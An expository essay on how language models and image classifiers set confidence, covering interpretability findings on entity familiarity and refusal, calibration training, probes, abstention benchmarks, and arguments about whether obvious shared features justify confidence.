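Language models can also decline to answer. Whether they do seems to depend partly on how familiar the subject's name is, which is different from whether the model can recall the requested fact.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features, they found some features that were active on known names and others that were active on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

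They then changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the chat version decline questions about known names. Strengthening a known-name feature made it invent facts about unknown names instead of declining. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the version that preceded chat training, so they suggest that chat training reused an existing signal of familiarity. They also found that the features affect later attention heads, the components that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model writes its answer.

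Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features for declining are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress these, and the model answers. Claude correctly said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it had no reason to recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model invented an answer for Batkin. This resembles the familiarity hypothesis about image classifiers, since the absence of something familiar leads the model to decline.

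This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model can't recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Anthropic reports that his name activated the known-answer features even though the model could not recall one of his papers, and that suppressing those features strongly enough made it decline to answer. A familiar name is good evidence that the model can answer some questions about a person, but weak evidence that it can answer a particular one.

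These interventions are good evidence that the features can make a model decline to answer or invent facts. They are weaker evidence about how often ordinary mistakes arise this way, because both groups used short, simple questions and pushed features to artificial strengths. Anthropic's method also relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, and its researchers report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A stronger test would collect many ordinary wrong answers and check how often suppressing the known-answer features turns them into refusals, and whether it also blocks right answers.

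### What fine-tuning puts in place of an answer

Training could teach a model to respond to unfamiliar questions in ways other than declining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to copy the answers given to such questions in its fine-tuning data.

Suppose the fine-tuning data includes the birth year of a footballer who never appeared in the original training text. The model can't recall the year, so the general lesson it can learn from many such examples is to answer with a plausible year. When someone later asks about another obscure footballer, it does the same. If the data had paired obscure footballers with "I don't know", it would have learned to write that instead.

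Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA and on multiple-choice exam questions. When they changed the answers in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions changed to match. The explanation is close to the one for image networks that drift towards a constant guess. If 40% of the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions have the answer B, a model will tend towards 40% confidence in B on any unfamiliar question, a figure that reflects the fine-tuning data and contains no information about the new question.

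This gives developers a way to teach a model to decline, but they first have to find out which examples are unfamiliar to that model. Examples about obscure people may also help little with questions like the one about Karpathy, where the name is familiar and only the fact is missing.

Later work shows that post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, also affects confidence on ordinary questions. Tan and colleagues compared three families of models on TriviaQA, using average token probability to measure confidence. In every family, the base model (the version before post-training) was better calibrated than the assistant. Olmo 2's developers had released a version from each stage. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.163 after training on example answers to 0.196 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.212 after reinforcement learning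 on tasks with checkable answers.

Stated percentages can also become less well calibrated. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding right answers but not good calibration. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but its ECE rose from 0.25 to 0.40. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.503, so the percentages barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The reward is the same for a wrong answer at 99% confidence as for one at 30%, so it does not encourage the model to state a lower figure.

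### Calibration on one subject, tested on another

Developers can reward good calibration directly, but only on questions whose answers they can check. Finlay and colleagues used 30,000 mathematics problems and then tested the result on other subjects. In their method, CALIBER, a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers) states its confidence as a percentage before the working and again after the answer.

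During training, the model attempts each problem several times. If six of eight attempts are right, the target for the first percentage is 0.75 on every attempt. The target for the second is 1 on the six right attempts and 0 on the two wrong ones. For each percentage, the model receives a reward of 1 − (confidence − target)², in addition to the reward for a right answer. The results below are for the percentage that the 30-billion-parameter model gives after its answer.

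| Test questions | Accuracy after training | ECE before training | ECE after training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (science) | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Training on mathematics clearly helped on other datasets, and calibration on GPQA was almost as good as on mathematics. On SimpleQA, however, the model's confidence still averaged roughly 45%, although only about 5% of its answers were right. The ranking of answers by confidence transferred better than the level of confidence. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error was five times as high as on mathematics, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did on mathematics.

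Tests on familiar questions can also hide differences between training methods. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that the confidence before the working had to predict one particular answer and the confidence after it had to predict the average. For a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the swapped version had almost the same ECE as the normal one on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028) but a much higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296). The larger model also had a higher ECE with the swap on every subject. Part of that gap may come from the training schedule, because both versions had 500 training steps but the split between an opening stage and training with all the rewards was apparently different.

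Temperature scaling is a correction that takes much less computation. It uses a constant chosen to match the model's confidence to its accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. If the model is right less often on another set, the same constant leaves it overconfident.

Tan and colleagues try to avoid this by using the base model as a reference. In the simplest version of BaseCal, the assistant writes an answer, the base model computes the probability of each token in it, and the average of these probabilities is the confidence. Another version uses less computation. It trains a linear formula to estimate the base model's last internal state from the assistant's. Neither version requires labels showing which answers are right.

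Tan and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and the version of BaseCal that needs less computation on one of four question sets, then tested them on the others. On the new sets, BaseCal's expected calibration error fell by 0.0005 on average, while that of temperature scaling rose by 0.0886. They conclude that BaseCal generalises, unlike temperature scaling.

BaseCal compares less favourably on the size of the error than on the change in it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the main comparison, ECE averaged about 0.06 for temperature scaling and 0.20 for BaseCal across the four sets when each method was fitted and tested on the same set. Adding the average changes gives roughly 0.15 and 0.20 on new sets. Temperature scaling would therefore still have the lower average error, even though its error increases more. BaseCal's main advantage is that it works without correct answers, which people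 often lack for unfamiliar questions.

### Why probes fail on new subjects

Probes read the model's internal activity directly, so they might find a general sign that an answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues trained probes on seven question sets and tested each probe on all seven. The probes usually transferred fairly well within a subject. For Olmo 3 7B, a probe trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems had a Brier score of 0.050 on a harder mathematics set, compared with 0.037 for a probe trained on similarly hard problems.

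Results across subjects were sometimes very poor. With gpt-oss-20b, the probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.863 on SimpleQA, much worse than the roughly 0.30 that random numbers would score. The model was right 95.8% of the time on GSM8K but only 3.9% of the time on SimpleQA. A probe that gave 95.8% confidence on every SimpleQA question would score between 0.84 and 0.88, so the real probe did about as badly as one that always gave the success rate from its training set. The probe trained on SimpleQA did similarly badly on GSM8K, scoring 0.853.

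Some probes transferred better between subjects. The probe trained on TriviaQA, where gpt-oss-20b was right 65% of the time, did slightly better on GSM8K than the probe trained on GSM8K itself. A probe probably learns more about the difference between right and wrong answers from a training set with many of both. Training on TriviaQA and GSM8K together greatly reduced the worst errors on SimpleQA but did not consistently help on general exams.

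A Brier score doesn't show whether such a probe only has the wrong overall level or also can no longer rank answers. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, measured ranking directly in a system that reads business documents. One model extracts values from a page, such as a name or an amount, and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, marks the box where each value appears. The researchers trained a linear probe on the smaller model's activations to predict whether the box was right.

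The probe fitted on one collection of business documents had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than guessing, when tested on FormNLU, a collection of financial notices. A probe of the same kind fitted on FormNLU, and tested on fields left out of the fitting, had an AUROC of 0.911. The activations therefore still contained information about which boxes were right, but the original probe used the wrong combination of activations.

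Suppose an internal number *a* is high on invoices when the box is right. On the new forms, *a* varies at random and another number, *b*, is high when the box is right. A probe that depends on *a* does no better than chance on these forms, although one using *b* would work. Harikrishnan and colleagues compared the weights of the two real probes and found a cosine of −0.06, where 1 means full agreement and values within about 0.1 of zero are typical of unrelated probes.

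A transferred probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks information about its own errors. But finding the better probe required right answers from the new forms. Temperature scaling can't close the gap in AUROC, because it rescales the scores without changing their order, and AUROC depends only on that order.

The 0.911 may also overstate how much the model represents about its errors. FormNLU has the same 12 fields on every form, so the new probe could have relied partly on a shortcut too, by learning which fields the model tends to get wrong. The problem was also worse after fine-tuning. Before the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B to mark boxes, a probe fitted on the original documents reached 0.846 on FormNLU, compared with 0.917 for one fitted on FormNLU itself. They caution that their measurements do not prove that the change in weights caused the loss of calibration.

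A small number of labels can restore much of the lost performance. Further training the full confidence system on 117 labelled fields from ten of the new forms raised its AUROC for boxes from 0.641 to 0.905. On a second new collection, training on 124 labelled fields raised it from 0.675 to 0.829. However, that training also lowered the AUROC of the system's other estimate, whether the extracted value is right, from 0.841 to 0.745. Training on a few labels can evidently harm a confidence score that had already transferred well.

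Harikrishnan and colleagues found the most stable signal outside the model, by using text-recognition software to check whether the words inside the box matched the extracted value. On documents like those in training, a system with this check had an AUROC of 0.797 for boxes, compared with 0.861 for one that used internal activations instead. On FormNLU, the system with the text check scored 0.778 and the one with activations scored 0.598. Matching words are close to what makes a box right, which may explain why they remained a good sign of a correct box when the documents changed.

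### Confidence under distraction

Another outside check is to alter the question and see whether the answer changes. Jawad and Caragea (2026) do this in *CaliDist* for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. After the model answers, they ask again with distracting text that points to a different answer, such as a false claim that Wikipedia supports that answer.

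They measure two effects. Prediction instability, μ, is the sum of the model's confidence in every changed answer, divided by the number of distractions. Confidence instability, δ, is the gap between the original confidence and the average confidence under distraction. These combine into a reliability score:

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model answers with 90% confidence and then faces four distractions. Three times it keeps its answer at 80%, and once it switches to another answer at 60%. Then μ is 0.6/4 = 0.15, the average confidence is 75%, δ is 0.15 and λ is about 5.7. CaliDist rescales λ to between 0 and 10, converts it with an S-shaped curve into a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the original confidence by that factor.

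Jawad and Caragea report that the method reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 23% to 7% across seven sets of questions and six models. They also found that accuracy fell sharply as prediction instability rose, so susceptibility to distraction helps predict whether an answer is right. Because the method uses stated percentages, it works even with models whose internals are closed.

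CaliDist's factor is always below 1, so it can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence. Dividing by δ makes the score very sensitive to tiny changes. If no answers change, a δ of 0.1 gives a λ of about 10 and a δ of 0.001 gives about 1,000, so one very steady answer can push the other answers' scores towards the bottom of the rescaled range. That steady answer could still be wrong if it rests on a strong shortcut. The shape of the curve comes from labelled examples of each task, so a new task raises the same transfer problem as it does for temperature scaling.

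### Declining to answer

Abstention depends on both the ranking and the threshold, and a threshold chosen on familiar documents can be useless on unfamiliar ones. In Harikrishnan and colleagues' system, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of accepted boxes that were correct from 89.8% to 95.9% on documents like those in training. On FormNLU, the same change discarded almost a third of the boxes accepted at 50%, and the share that were correct fell slightly, from 68.4% to 66.8%. People would have had to review many more boxes without any improvement in the accuracy of the rest.

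A model should abstain from answering some questions, however much it can recall. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of such questions in *AbstentionBench*, including questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. They tested 20 language models and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such models are trained on most. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

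A possible cause is the way developers score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% confident.

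In its post about that paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got about 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini about 46%. Both models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, but it shows that a model can decline far more questions while answering almost as many correctly. But every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the result is little evidence of how models handle the false premises and missing details in AbstentionBench.

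## Should confidence follow the obviousness of shared features?

Abstention works only if a model's confidence drops when its answer is likely to be wrong. In practice, both image classifiers and language models tend to be confident when a new case has enough familiar features, and networks overuse features that are easy to extract. Someone could defend this behaviour with a short argument:

1. The features that a new case shares with old cases are the evidence that links them.
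2. The more obvious a shared feature is, the stronger that evidence.
3. Confidence should match the strength of the evidence.

If all three premises are true, confidence should rise with the obviousness of the shared features.

The premise that confidence should match the evidence is hard to reject, since calibration means much the same thing. It still applies when some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor should order the biopsy even when the chance of a tumour is only about 5%, but the doctor still needs to know that the chance is 5%.

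The premise about shared features is mostly right but incomplete. What a model has learned can only apply to a new case through something the new case has in common with the old ones. Differences are evidence too, however, and they can even strengthen a conclusion. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, reviews 25 years of psychology experiments and describes one in which people judged whether German shepherds can bite through barbed wire. Some of the arguments started from the fact that Dobermans can do it, and others from the fact that poodles can. Dobermans are more like German shepherds, but people found the argument from poodles stronger, presumably because a stronger dog should manage whatever a poodle can. (Heit also suggests that people may already assume that other fierce dogs can do it, so that the poodle adds variety to the evidence.)

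The remaining premise, that obvious features are stronger evidence, is ambiguous. "Strong evidence" could mean that the feature is certainly there or that it reliably indicates the answer.

### Seeing a feature and knowing what it means

We can separate the two meanings by splitting the probability that an answer is right:

P(answer | input) = P(feature present | input) × P(answer | feature present, domain) + P(feature absent | input) × P(answer | feature absent, domain)

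The domain is the setting the case comes from, such as a particular hospital or photo collection. The formula assumes that the input affects the answer only through this one feature.

Obviousness affects the probability that the feature is present. The probability of the answer given the feature depends on predictivity, which the training data can show, and on stability, which it usually can't. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model reads the feature correctly with probability r, and a correct reading points to the right answer with probability p. If a misreading always points to the opposite answer, then

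confidence = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

When p is 0.85, a model that reads the feature correctly 90% of the time (r = 0.9) should be 78% confident. If r rises to 0.99, it should be 84% confident. Even a perfect reading justifies only 85%, however obvious the feature is. If a distribution shift lowers p to 0.5, the model should be 50% confident whatever the value of r.

The trees behind the gull show the same thing with real data. A land background is a less reliable sign of a landbird in the Waterbirds test pictures than in the training pictures. The trees are equally easy to see in both sets, so how obvious they are doesn't indicate how much a classifier should rely on them.

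### When an obvious feature and a subtle one conflict

Most inputs have several features, so obviousness might still help a model decide between them. Suppose an obvious feature has a predictivity of 0.85 and a subtle one 0.90. Suppose also that the two answers are equally common and that the features are independent given the answer, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more or less likely.

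The features are easiest to combine as odds. The obvious feature favours its answer by 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, and the subtle one favours its answer by 9 to 1. When they agree, we multiply the odds to get 51 to 1, or 98% confidence. When they conflict, we divide 9 by 5.7 to get about 1.6 to 1, or 61% confidence in the subtle feature's answer.

Now suppose the model is used in a new setting where the obvious feature no longer predicts the answer and is right only half the time. The model should then be 90% confident in the subtle feature's answer, whether or not the two features agree.

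Usually nobody knows whether the link is intact or broken. If both are equally likely, the obvious feature is right with probability ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.675, or odds of about 2.1 to 1. Confidence in the subtle feature's answer should then be 95% when the features agree and 81% when they conflict. The 81% is closer to 90% than to 61% because a conflict is evidence that the link is broken. The features conflict in 22% of cases if the link is intact and in 50% if it is broken, so a conflict lowers the chance that the link is intact from 50% to about 31%.

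| The obvious feature's link to the answer | Confidence in the subtle feature's answer when both agree | When they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 61% |
| Intact or gone, with even odds | 95% | 81% |
| Gone | 90% | 90% |
| Reversed (right 15% of the time) | 61% | 98% |

The obvious feature is equally obvious in every row. A model therefore can't choose the right row by how easily it extracts the feature.

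Suppose a model lets obviousness increase its confidence by counting the obvious feature twice. When the features conflict, the odds for the obvious feature's answer become about 32 to 9, so the model gives that answer with 78% confidence. Its confidence should be 39% if the link is intact, 19% if there is an even chance that the link is intact, and 10% if the link is gone. When the features agree, the error is small, because the model's confidence is 99.7% and should be 98%. A test set in which the two features nearly always agree would therefore hardly reveal the problem.

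These numbers hold only if the features are independent. If both features are wrong together in 5% of cases, rather than the 1.5% that independence implies, the justified confidence is 94% when they agree and 67% when they conflict. The two features that Hermann and colleagues used were correlated, so the table does not apply to their networks. Correlation still doesn't justify basing confidence on obviousness, because how obvious the features are doesn't show how correlated they are.

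### Where obviousness does justify confidence

A model misreads obvious features less often, which can be a good reason to trust them. In the worked example, the model read both features perfectly. If it instead misreads the subtle feature 20% of the time, its reading of that feature points to the right answer in only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. When the features conflict, the model should then go with the obvious one, at about 67% confidence. The obvious feature becomes the better evidence once the model misreads the subtle one more than 6.25% of the time, which could easily happen with a bird's shape in thick fog.

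So a model is sometimes right to prefer an obvious feature that is less predictive, because of the rate of misreading, which people can measure and include in the calculation. The 67% also assumes that the obvious feature is still linked to the answer. If it isn't, the only evidence left is the subtle feature, the blurry shape, and the model should be 74% confident in the answer that shape supports.

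A model can reasonably be less confident when shared features are missing, since their absence can be a sign of a new class, but this doesn't mean its confidence should be high whenever they are present.

Suppose a model gets 80% of its cases right, and the expected features are present in 95% of those cases and in 60% of the cases it gets wrong. The chance that an answer is right then drops from 80% to 33% if the features are missing, but rises only to 86% if they are present. The gain would be smaller still if the new cases included many lookalikes from new classes, since these have the familiar features too.

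### Similarity as a guide to nature

A broader defence is that natural features tend to occur together. An animal with feathers almost certainly has a beak and lays eggs, so an obvious feature is often a good guide to hidden ones. People routinely rely on this. In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues proposed that an argument from some kinds of animal to another seems stronger when the animals are more similar. Their second factor, as Heit describes it, is how well the known animals cover the wider category that includes them all.

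Relying on similarity can also work well, according to work cited in *Using Tversky’s contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments* (Galesic, Goode and colleagues, 2018). Read and Grushka-Cockayne showed that similarity can support accurate judgements of likelihood. Tenenbaum and Griffiths found that models based on similarity can come fairly close to ideal probabilistic reasoning with much simpler calculations.

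This defence needs a definition of similarity. In Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, the similarity of object a to object b depends on their sets of features, A and B:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The three terms cover the features that both objects have, those that only a has, and those that only b has. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task, and f measures how salient the features are. Tversky lists intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and informational content among the sources of salience.

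Suppose two animals share a stripe with a salience of 3, and each has one feature of its own with a salience of 1. If θ is 1 and the other two weights are ½, their similarity is 3 − ½ − ½ = 2. If a brighter stripe raises its salience to 5, their similarity rises to 4, though the animals still have the same features. Anyone who judged likelihood by this kind of similarity would become more confident as the shared feature became more obvious. But Tversky meant the theory to describe how people judge similarity, and contrasted it with the theory of rational choice, which is about how people ought to decide.

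Galesic and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to people's judgements of likelihood. They invented citizens of 15th-century Florence and described them by their personalities. Each question showed two pairs of citizens, one described with six adjectives per person and the other with two. The extra adjectives were near-synonyms, so they probably added little information.

One group of respondents chose which of two pairs of citizens was more likely to belong to the same family, and picked the pair with the longer descriptions 53% of the time. Another group chose which pair was less likely to be related, and picked that same pair 65% of the time. If the judgements were consistent, these figures would add up to 100%, but they came to 118%, so richer descriptions made the citizens seem both more and less likely to be relatives. The two groups had only 51 members in total, and Galesic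 and colleagues acknowledge that the personalities were more prominent in the task than the information about the number of families. Still, the experiment is a direct example of people's judgements following how much there was to notice.

A more basic difficulty is that the relevant similarity depends on the question. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and property effects in inductive reasoning*, told people that one kind of animal had a property and asked how likely another kind was to have it. When the property was anatomical, such as a liver with two chambers, people made stronger inferences from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks. When it was a habit, such as feeding at night, they made stronger inferences from tigers, because tigers and hawks both hunt.

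No single ranking of similarity can produce both results, since chickens would have to be both more and less similar to hawks than tigers are. In a third experiment, Heit and Rubinstein found that only anatomical similarity affected inferences about anatomy, but both anatomical and behavioural similarity affected inferences about behaviour. Medin, Gentner and Goldstone describe a related complaint among psychologists, that similarity is too flexible to explain how people organise their concepts. A person or a model needs to know something about the property to choose which kind of similarity to use.

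People also seem to know which properties vary. Heit recounts a 1983 study by Nisbett and co-workers about an imaginary island. After hearing that one sample of a substance called floridium conducted electricity, people expected nearly all floridium to conduct it. After hearing that one member of the Barratos tribe was obese, they were reluctant to conclude much about the others, but they did generalise from one member's skin colour. The evidence was a single case each time, but people drew different conclusions because they knew how much each property usually varies within a group, which is close to knowing how stable it is.

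The variety of the evidence matters for a similar reason. In an experiment by López that Heit describes, people learned that lions had some property and wanted to know whether all mammals had it. They could check one more animal, and they consistently chose goats over leopards. Leopards share more obvious features with lions, so finding the property in leopards would add little. Finding it in goats would show that it holds despite larger differences between animals.

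More varied examples do not always make a conclusion more convincing. Osherson and colleagues found that people were less willing to conclude that bees have a property when told that flies and orangutans have it than when told only that flies do. Their explanation was that the orangutan makes people think of animals in general, and flies are much less typical of animals than of insects.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a sharp version of the problem in 1955. For some chosen future date, an object is "grue" if it is examined before that date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second implies that an emerald dug up after the date will be blue.

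Someone could take the "grue" example as support for relying on obvious features. "Green" is a natural description and "grue" is a contrived one, so preferring the obvious feature gives the sensible prediction. Countless strange rules fit any set of data, so a learner needs some preference of this kind to generalise at all.

But Goodman's puzzle also shows how much the preference depends on the learner. Let "bleen" cover blue objects examined before the date and green objects that nobody examined by then. For someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the contrived term, meaning grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was that some terms are better entrenched than others because people have used them in more past predictions. That track record is some evidence that a feature will remain useful for prediction.

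The features people find obvious are probably often ones that have proved useful, because evolution and experience have made us quick to notice those. The same could be true of a network with broad training, like the pretrained one for which the difference between cats and dogs was more available than fur colour. But a feature can also be available to a network because it covers many pixels, as a background does, and that doesn't show it has been useful before. Obviousness is therefore a reasonable basis for a first guess between rules that fit equally well, but a poor reason to be confident in that guess.

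### What people can check

Obvious features may also have a practical advantage if they are obvious to people too. When a classifier labels the gull a landbird and shows that it relied on the trees, anyone can see what went wrong. A feature spread across thousands of slightly altered pixels would be much harder to check. This is a good reason to prefer models whose reasoning people can inspect, and it may justify more confidence, but only after someone has checked.

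People can usually confirm that an obvious feature is present, but they find it harder to judge whether the model will be right on another case with the same feature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this with questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

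Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the judgements, predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether people would revise their estimates, compared with 0.60 for a simpler method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. By BERT's estimates, people were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one.

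People's expectations were sometimes badly wrong even when two questions shared obvious features. One question described three friends who swap positions during a football match and asked where Claire ends up. After seeing Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, answer it correctly, people became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question about Alice, but it got that one wrong. People also expected a model that had solved an economics problem to manage simple arithmetic, but it failed.

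Vafa and colleagues argue that a better model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic questions. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. If its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the weaker model makes no mistakes on the arithmetic it is given.

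They then compared eight language models with people's estimated expectations, using a score that rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. The weight on wrong answers depends on how cautious the user is. For someone who uses a model whenever its chance of being right seems to exceed 50%, GPT-4 scored best (0.569). For someone who requires 99%, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best (0.392).

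The reversal at 99% is weak evidence that GPT-4 was more misleading than smaller models. The gap is only 0.013, the comparison used 500 pairs of questions, and the expectations were BERT's predictions, not people's own reports. The scores themselves are more informative than the gap. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, so a value near 0.38 implies that people's estimated confidence in those answers averaged roughly 60%, whichever model gave them.

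The study did not measure how obvious the shared features were, so it cannot show that obviousness caused the mistakes. The models it tested are also old, and people have since had years to learn where language models fail. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that people can make up for a model's misplaced confidence just by looking at what two cases have in common.

### The whale and the plucked chicken

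A whale has fins and a streamlined body, and it lives in the sea. Someone who has mostly seen these features on fish might be 97% confident that it breathes through gills. That confidence could be well calibrated on their photo collection, if 97% of the animals with these features there are fish. On a whale-watching trip, the features are just as obvious, but most of the animals that have them breathe air. The tail is a less obvious but much better guide, since a whale's tail is horizontal and a fish's is vertical.

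The whale's shape, its obvious feature, is much more useful than its lungs for judging whether it can move through water easily. In this way the whale is like Heit and Rubinstein's hawk, which resembles a chicken for one purpose and a tiger for another.

Even young children can sometimes look past appearances. In 1986, Gelman and Markman tested whether children would extend a fact about one animal to a similar-looking animal or to one of the same kind. Heit reports that children who learned a biological fact about a blackbird preferred to extend it to a flamingo over a bat, although the bat looks more like a blackbird, but did not show this preference for properties such as texture. The finding is disputed, since in other experiments with invented categories, children aged four and five could sort the items by category but went by appearance when predicting a hidden property.

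A clever description can also hide the features that matter. In one story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes plucked a chicken and said he had brought a man. The Academy then added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. *AI safety as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails* interprets Plato's definition as a pointer that picked out people well enough among the things an Athenian was likely to see. The definition failed because Diogenes deliberately made something new that fit it.

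Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has worked for years on the general problem, which he calls concept extrapolation. Examples in the 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from AXRP, include extending the concept of mass to a world that obeys special relativity and deciding whether an unusual combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

In August 2026, Armstrong tried a disguised version of the plucked-chicken story on Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic. In his prompt, a scientist has defined humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that he is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that he fits the definition. Claude sided with the objector. It noted the similarity to the story about Plato and even suggested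 that the sceptic should have found a plucked bird, but it did not raise the possibility that the small, pale fellow was one.

Armstrong thinks the example shows what current models lack. In his account, people handle new situations by noticing that something doesn't fit, working out which features matter, and then weighing the relevant concepts. He thinks language models are good at the weighing, but that it only helps if someone has already chosen the right features. People choose these features largely by instinct, so he doubts that models can learn to do it just by reading more human writing.

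In terms of the two probabilities, Claude read the description accurately, but what the description implied was uncertain because somebody might have been trying to mislead. The word "fellow" nearly always refers to a person, so Claude reasonably thought the fellow was probably human. But it should have expressed some doubt, especially after recognising the story.

However, the example is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It is one answer to one prompt, and Armstrong agrees that the wording was misleading. He reports no test of how many people would have suspected a chicken. Recent models' much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3's new environments also suggest that models can at least sometimes work out what matters in an unfamiliar situation, although some of those scores depended on software people had designed around the model.

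One reader replied that the problem was a lack of information. Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, and a single look gives far more detail than a short phrase. The reader estimated that five tokens of text contain about 83 bits. A model with a good description of the whole scene might not be fooled. Armstrong accepted that this could solve the chicken problem, but argued that describing a scene correctly is itself an unsolved problem. He pointed to self-driving cars, which in his view still need human oversight because they don't handle new situations consistently.

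The reader is probably right about the chicken, since Armstrong's wording doesn't make clear what the listener was holding. But whoever describes the scene still has to judge what is relevant enough to include. Another reader said that language models generalise less well than people, but that the gap is smaller than many think, and suggested household robotics as a better test than most benchmarks.

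Armstrong notes that both sides can read the same history as support, because models keep improving at each task people set them while new situations keep exposing new failures. To find out whether models are unusually bad at judging relevance, researchers would have to give the same misleading descriptions to people and to models, and compare how often their replies include a question about what is being described.

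## Confidence from disagreement between rival explanations

An obvious feature stays just as obvious when it stops predicting the answer, so a model needs some other sign that it should be less confident. The main alternative is to compare different rules that fit the training data equally well. On this view, confidence should fall when those rules give different answers for a new case.

Suppose every waterbird in the training pictures had been on water and every landbird on land. "Go by the bird" and "go by the background" would then both label every training picture correctly. Both rules also label a gull at sea "waterbird", so the model can be confident there whichever rule is right. For a gull in a forest, the bird rule gives "waterbird" and the background rule gives "landbird", so confidence in "waterbird" should be about w, the probability that the bird rule is right. The training pictures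 can't raise or lower w, because both rules fit them equally well. With no other reason to prefer either rule, confidence should be 50%.

Someone can always invent a rule like Goodman's "grue", which fits all the old cases but gives a different answer for the new one. A model that counted every rule equally would never be confident about a new case. Any practical method therefore has to limit which rules count, and its confidence is only as reliable as that choice.

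### Many models, one test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of

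β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, and in the second under 5%.

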